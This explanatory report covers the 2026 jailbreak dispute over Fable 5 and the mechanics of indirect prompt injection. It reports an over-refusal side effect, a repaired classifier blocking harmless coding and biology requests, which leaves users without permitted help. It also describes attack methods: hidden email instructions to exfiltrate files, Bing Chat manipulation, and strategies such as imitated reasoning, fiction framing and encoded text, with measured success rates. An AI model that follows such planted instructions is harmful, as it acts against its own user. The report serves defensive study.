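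Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way to get security information that Fable 5 was supposed to withhold, and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that the White House learned of it almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on an 11 June call with officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos.

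The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic did neither. At 5:21 pm it received an order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, and by about 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone.

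Anthropic published its objections the same evening in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger, and pointed out that other public models could find the same minor flaws. It also argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak, if applied as a general rule, would stop every leading company from releasing new models.

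#### The government's reasons

Officials had other information besides Jassy's remark. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called the administration. Officials told Anthropic that a National Security Agency review of Amazon's findings was "proof" of the problem, according to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter that summarised Politico's reporting. Anthropic had said repeatedly that models of the Mythos class were too dangerous for general release. If so, a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards could matter far more than the same flaw in a weaker model. An administration official gave Axios roughly this reason for not acting against other companies' models.

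The government also thought that Anthropic was not taking the report seriously. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

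Trust was already low. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 on a government-approved list. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Anthropic gives a different account of the day. It says Amodei was on the phone soon after the first request and asked for more time and information, while the government set a deadline without explaining the threat. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company.

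Much of the disagreement came from judging the jailbreak by different standards. Anthropic looked at what the method had produced, which was little, while officials worried about what else it might produce from a model with these abilities. Their worry was reasonable. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's own launch documents, the UK AI Security Institute needed only hours to develop a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5, and days to extend it to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. But a 90-minute deadline left no time to find out what else Amazon's method could produce, including whether it worked on longer tasks.

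Later tests favoured Anthropic, according to the company's account of the redeployment. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. CAISI's verdict is public only through Anthropic, which had an interest in quoting it.

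#### The repair and its price

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after a review of the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 was back online on 1 July.

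The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 now censored basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Anthropic said it would try to reduce the false alarms.

According to Anthropic, the jailbreak unlocked only requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless but which the classifiers block as a precaution. The fix therefore mainly stopped Fable 5 from doing work that Anthropic considered safe. The 99% figure covers one known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier will block new ones.

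### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed measure of how serious Amazon's finding was. In July Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak's total score on four criteria places it in one of five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each band is several times as serious as the one below.

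A jailbreak that provides nothing beyond existing tools gets CJS-0 without further scoring, however easy it is to find and use. Assessors may raise the level the formula produces, for example when a fix is unlikely soon, but may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw when no other tool could find it would have received a higher rating. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 now, because the score depends on what else is available on the day of the assessment, and every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

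If Anthropic's findings are right, Amazon's jailbreak would also be rated CJS-0, because weaker public models did the same work. The scale alone would not have ended the dispute, because Anthropic would have been grading its own product and officials had already rejected its argument about other models. But with the scale, both sides would have known what to check first.

CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it on models across the industry, and match the response to the risk, from a patch to a shutdown. CNAS's criteria overlap with Anthropic's but add "depth", which is whether the jailbreak still works in a long conversation or an extended task. Depth matters for cyberattacks because a single answer may achieve little.

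In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual scale for flaws in ordinary software.

### Reporting channels and secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must first apply and sign a secrecy agreement. The developer then grades each finding by criteria that participants cannot see.

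There is good reason to keep a jailbreak secret while it still works, since anyone could use it once it was published. The agreements go further, and Anthropic's forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. In conventional software security, by contrast, researchers have usually kept a flaw secret for a few months while the company prepared a fix, and then published it.

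The Fable 5 dispute led to a more open reporting channel. Anthropic now accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks for that model from anyone through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Participants don't sign a secrecy agreement, may warn other affected companies, and may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The company doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel doesn't cover weapons. Anthropic has also promised that a team will watch its main reporting channels around the clock and that it will begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the highest severity.

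Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and asks people to report them through the feedback buttons in its products instead. Bounties suit flaws that one team can find and fix completely, and few jailbreaks are like that.

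Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The *Rapid Response* results support them for classifiers. Google is right that the deeper weakness takes longer to fix, and there are theoretical reasons to doubt that anyone can remove it completely. But a quick repair is still worth making in the meantime. That requires an example of the jailbreak, and Google's feedback button is a poor way to get one. Users can mark an answer as unsafe, but they have no place to describe the method that produced it, and nobody confirms that the report arrived.

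Barton-Cooper had a similar experience with SpaceXAI in October 2025, after sending the company's safety address a report of a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of answers about a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply. Developers may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest in how developers handle reports, because Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for their developers. Gleave says even FAR.AI has no guarantee that a developer will act on its reports.

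All this makes it very hard to say how long a typical fix takes. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier no more than 22 days after its launch, but that period included two weeks of negotiations, and few developers have such a strong incentive to hurry. For most other jailbreaks, the public doesn't know when the developer received a report or when it deployed a fix.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would take in reports, grade them, notify every affected company and publish how long each took to respond. They base the idea on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that feeds reports about AI models into the center's existing process, though developers are free to ignore the reports they receive.

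## How indirect prompt injection differs

Refusal training and account bans protect against a user who wants something forbidden. In an indirect prompt injection, the user has done nothing wrong.

Suppose an editor at the publisher of the detective novel has an AI assistant that can read email, open files and send messages. The editor asks for a summary of the morning's mail. One email, from a stranger, discusses a book fair but also contains an instruction to send the stranger the manuscript of the next novel. The editor may not see this instruction, since the stranger can make the text invisible on the screen. If the assistant obeys, the stranger learns the ending without ever writing to the assistant directly.

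Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The researchers built a mock assistant with access to email and an address book, and showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant send the same instructions to the user's contacts. If those people had similar assistants, the message could spread like a computer worm.

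They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat by hiding instructions in a web page that the chatbot read for the user. In one session, Bing Chat talked with a user who was playing a journalist until it had the user's name, then urged the user to follow a link that contained the name in scrambled form. The hidden instructions were to be persuasive without raising suspicion, but they did not include specific tactics. The paper shows that such attacks were possible in 2023 but gives no success rates.

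### Attacker, victim and access

| | Direct jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The user | Anyone who can put text where the assistant will read it |
| Who suffers | Usually other people or the developer | Usually the user |
| What the attacker sees | Every answer and refusal | Often nothing, unless the attack works |
| What the attacker gains | Content that the model should refuse to give | Actions with the user's access, such as sending files |
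| Who can repair it | Mainly the model's developer and provider | Also whoever builds the application and decides what it may do |

Someone attempting a jailbreak can read a refusal and reword the request within seconds, while the stranger who emails the editor probably hears nothing if the assistant ignores the instruction. But the stranger can set up the same assistant on a private account, test emails until one works, and then send it to thousands of people. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for AI agents, says indirect injection takes fewer resources and is more resilient than direct injection. It argues that the main danger comes from persistence and scale, since even a moderate success rate leads to more successful attacks as agents handle more material.

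Account bans are of little use here because the stranger doesn't need an account with the assistant's provider, and banning the account where the attack took place would punish the editor.

The harmful action can also look ordinary. The editor might ask the assistant to send a manuscript to somebody on any working day, so a classifier that looks for weapons or malware wouldn't flag it. Sending the manuscript is harmful only because the editor didn't want it sent, whereas instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them.

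These differences are only tendencies, because a user can also misuse an assistant's access directly. In a 2025 competition, a user persuaded an AI medical assistant to open another patient's records. The attacker typed the request, as in any jailbreak, but the assistant took an action that harmed a third person.

### Why the remedies part

An assistant could resist indirect prompt injection by giving less weight to instructions from less trusted sources. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to do this. The developer's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, then text from web pages and other tool results. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it fits the higher-ranking ones, and otherwise ignore it. If it can't continue without obeying a conflicting instruction, it should refuse.

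The researchers taught the model to follow compatible instructions by splitting requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placing the parts at different levels, and training the model to answer as if they had all come from the top level. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them. In the editor's case, that means giving an ordinary summary of the morning's mail.

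The training made GPT-3.5 Turbo much more resistant to several kinds of attack, including indirect injections through tools that the training examples had not covered. For simplicity, Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction on a web page or in a tool's output as one to ignore. That rule is too strict when a user asks an assistant to follow the instructions in a colleague's email.

*When Context Gets Root* (2026) reports that providers now train models to follow such a ranking. The ranking works only if the application labels each source correctly. If it labels the stranger's email as a message from the editor, the model will treat the stranger's instruction as the editor's.

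In some tasks, such as translation, the model never needs to obey the text it processes, so developers can train it to treat all of that text as data. But this separation is only a learned behaviour, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against relying on it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the NCSC's David C writes that current models do not enforce a security boundary inside the prompt.

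Developers can enforce a boundary outside the model instead. For example, before the assistant opens any email, the application can fix the list of steps that the editor's request needs. A summary requires reading and writing but not sending, so the stranger's instruction cannot add a step that sends a file. The email could still distort the summary. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to misreport what its sources said, which required no action beyond answering the user.

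A developer can also limit what the assistant is able to do. If the publisher's assistant cannot send manuscripts outside the company, it doesn't matter how convincing the stranger's email is. According to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*, the NCSC advises developers to treat a language model as a "confusable deputy", something that an outsider may trick into misusing its authority, and to design the rest of the system so that a tricked model can do little damage. Such limits make the assistant less useful. Requiring the editor to approve every outgoing message is safer, but it gives the editor more work, and they may start approving messages without reading them.

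None of these remedies solves the problem of direct jailbreaks. The reader of the detective novel was allowed to ask for scenes, so a chatbot that ranks its sources correctly must still recognise that a scene with the retired inspector would break the publisher's rule. If a user asks a model with no system message for help with a weapon, the conversation may contain no higher-ranking instruction. Removing the model's tools does not help either, because the harm comes from the answer itself.

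Wallace and colleagues similarly note that jailbreaks often don't conflict with any earlier instruction. They included no jailbreaks in the training, yet the model's resistance to them rose by more than 30%. The ranking alone probably doesn't explain this, because the test placed the jailbreaks in the system message, which the ranking gives the highest priority. The training may have made the model more resistant to anything that looked like an attack. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

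Refusals play little part in stopping indirect attacks. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that use tools, found that an average of 19.6% of indirect attacks succeeded against models with no added defences, yet no model refused more than 1.0% of the time. Most of the failed attacks must therefore have failed because the model overlooked the instruction, ignored it or tried to carry it out and failed.

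### What the competitions measured

The largest direct comparison comes from a public competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 people, competing for $171,800 in prizes, made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. The models worked as agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios, such as a shopping assistant that knew its user was 14 and had to refuse to buy a gun. Participants could type their attacks into the chat or hide them in material the agent read. Automated judges assessed the results, and experts from the British and American government institutes handled appeals.

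More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. Indirect attacks had a much higher success rate in each category where the researchers measured both:

| What the attacker tried to get | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The 62,000 successes are about 3.4% of the 1.8 million attempts. The percentages in the table are higher, probably because the researchers divided successes by user sessions, and a session can include several attempts.

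The gap was widest for actions, where indirect attacks succeeded nearly nine times as often as direct ones. That fits the editor's case, in which the harmful action looks like normal work. But the comparison was not a controlled experiment, because participants chose which attacks to try, and the two kinds of attack may have involved different scenarios. The total for direct attacks also includes a fourth category, conflicting objectives, which has no result for indirect attacks. The models are also more than a year old now.

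A later competition tested only indirect attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user. In one scenario, which closely resembles the editor's morning mail, a user asks for urgent emails, and hidden text in a marketing message makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

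Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates can't be used to measure how much models had improved since the first competition, because the scenarios and the definition of success were different. Dziemian and colleagues regard them as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. Participants could read the whole conversation before the injected text and knew exactly which action to aim for, while the stranger in the editor's case would have to guess both. The organisers had also asked providers to turn off their extra filters. However, participants had only one message and could not adapt to the agent's reply within a conversation.

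Participants also broke SecAlign-70B, one of the 13 models, which Meta had trained specifically to resist injection attacks. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition with newer models, with rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Developers' own tests show rapid improvement. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the resistance rates from which the second row follows:

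| Model | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |

OpenAI uses "direct" here only for attacks in which a user tries to override the system's or developer's instructions. It tests jailbreaks separately, so the 0.01% is not their success rate. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also used to train GPT-6 Astra, so the model may do worse against people or programs that use different methods.

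Even a 0.21% success rate can be enough for an attacker who doesn't care which victims are affected. If a stranger sent an email with that success rate to 100,000 people with such assistants, about 210 of the assistants would follow its instructions.

Comparing models from different companies is harder than comparing two from the same company. VentureBeat contrasts OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 with the 31.5% success rate that Anthropic reported for attacks on a browser agent. OpenAI used known attacks on one kind of target, while Anthropic used an attacker that adapted to the model, in 129 browser environments. The 31.5% was also the rate before additional safeguards. The two figures are therefore weak evidence of whose model is safer.

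### Whether injection can be solved

OpenAI does not expect to eliminate these attacks. Its ChatGPT Atlas browser has an agent that reads web pages and clicks and types as the user would. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes using an automated attacker to find weaknesses in this agent before criminals do. It compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reports.

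The NCSC has reached much the same conclusion. It warns that developers may never fully prevent the attack and advises them to concentrate on reducing the damage, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. Language models still have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection.

GPT-6 Astra's later results are much better than its predecessor's, but they do not contradict either warning, because an attack can become rare and still be possible. Willison (2026) made this point about an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts. Training seemed to make attacks much harder, but a more skilled attacker might still succeed, so Willison advised against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

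Doubts about preventing prompt injection resemble the impossibility results for jailbreaks, but the practical consequences differ. Even if an assistant's model sometimes follows a stranger's instructions, a company can make the assistant fairly safe by controlling what it does next. If a chat model writes dangerous instructions, the company can keep them from the user only by using a classifier to stop the answer.

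### Where the two attacks meet

When Greshake and colleagues typed known jailbreak prompts into Bing Chat, it ended the conversation, but when they hid such prompts in a web page, the model followed them. Microsoft's filters apparently checked what the user typed but not what the model read. An instruction hidden in encoded form also worked, because the model decoded and followed it.

Participants in the 2026 competition used many techniques familiar from jailbreaks. Dziemian and colleagues had language models label the strategies in each attempt:

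| Strategy in the hidden text | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text that imitates the model's own reasoning | 4.3% |
| A simulation, game or story | 3.7% |
| Encoded or invisible text | 3.4% |
| A new persona for the assistant | 3.3% |
| Other languages | 1.9% |

Attempts combined about four strategies on average, so these rates do not isolate the effect of any one strategy. The result for imitated reasoning fits the finding by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell that models identify speakers partly by style. The most widely reusable attack also relied on fiction. It presented the situation as a simulation and, with only small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

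An attacker's prompt can also reach the model as the user's own message. Greshake and colleagues describe attackers who trick people into pasting a harmful prompt into a chat, for example by slipping it into text that the victims copy from a website. The prompt then has the user's rank, so ranking the sources gives no protection in that case.

A user may also knowingly upload a file that contains hidden instructions, hoping the model will accept from a document what it would refuse in a chat. This is a direct jailbreak because the user is the attacker, even though the instructions arrive the way an indirect injection would. A model that ignores instructions in files will resist at first, but the user can then tell it to do what the file says. The model must then decide whether to obey a user who is entitled to give it instructions. A provider that later finds the file may not be able to tell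 whether the account holder is an attacker to ban or a victim to warn.
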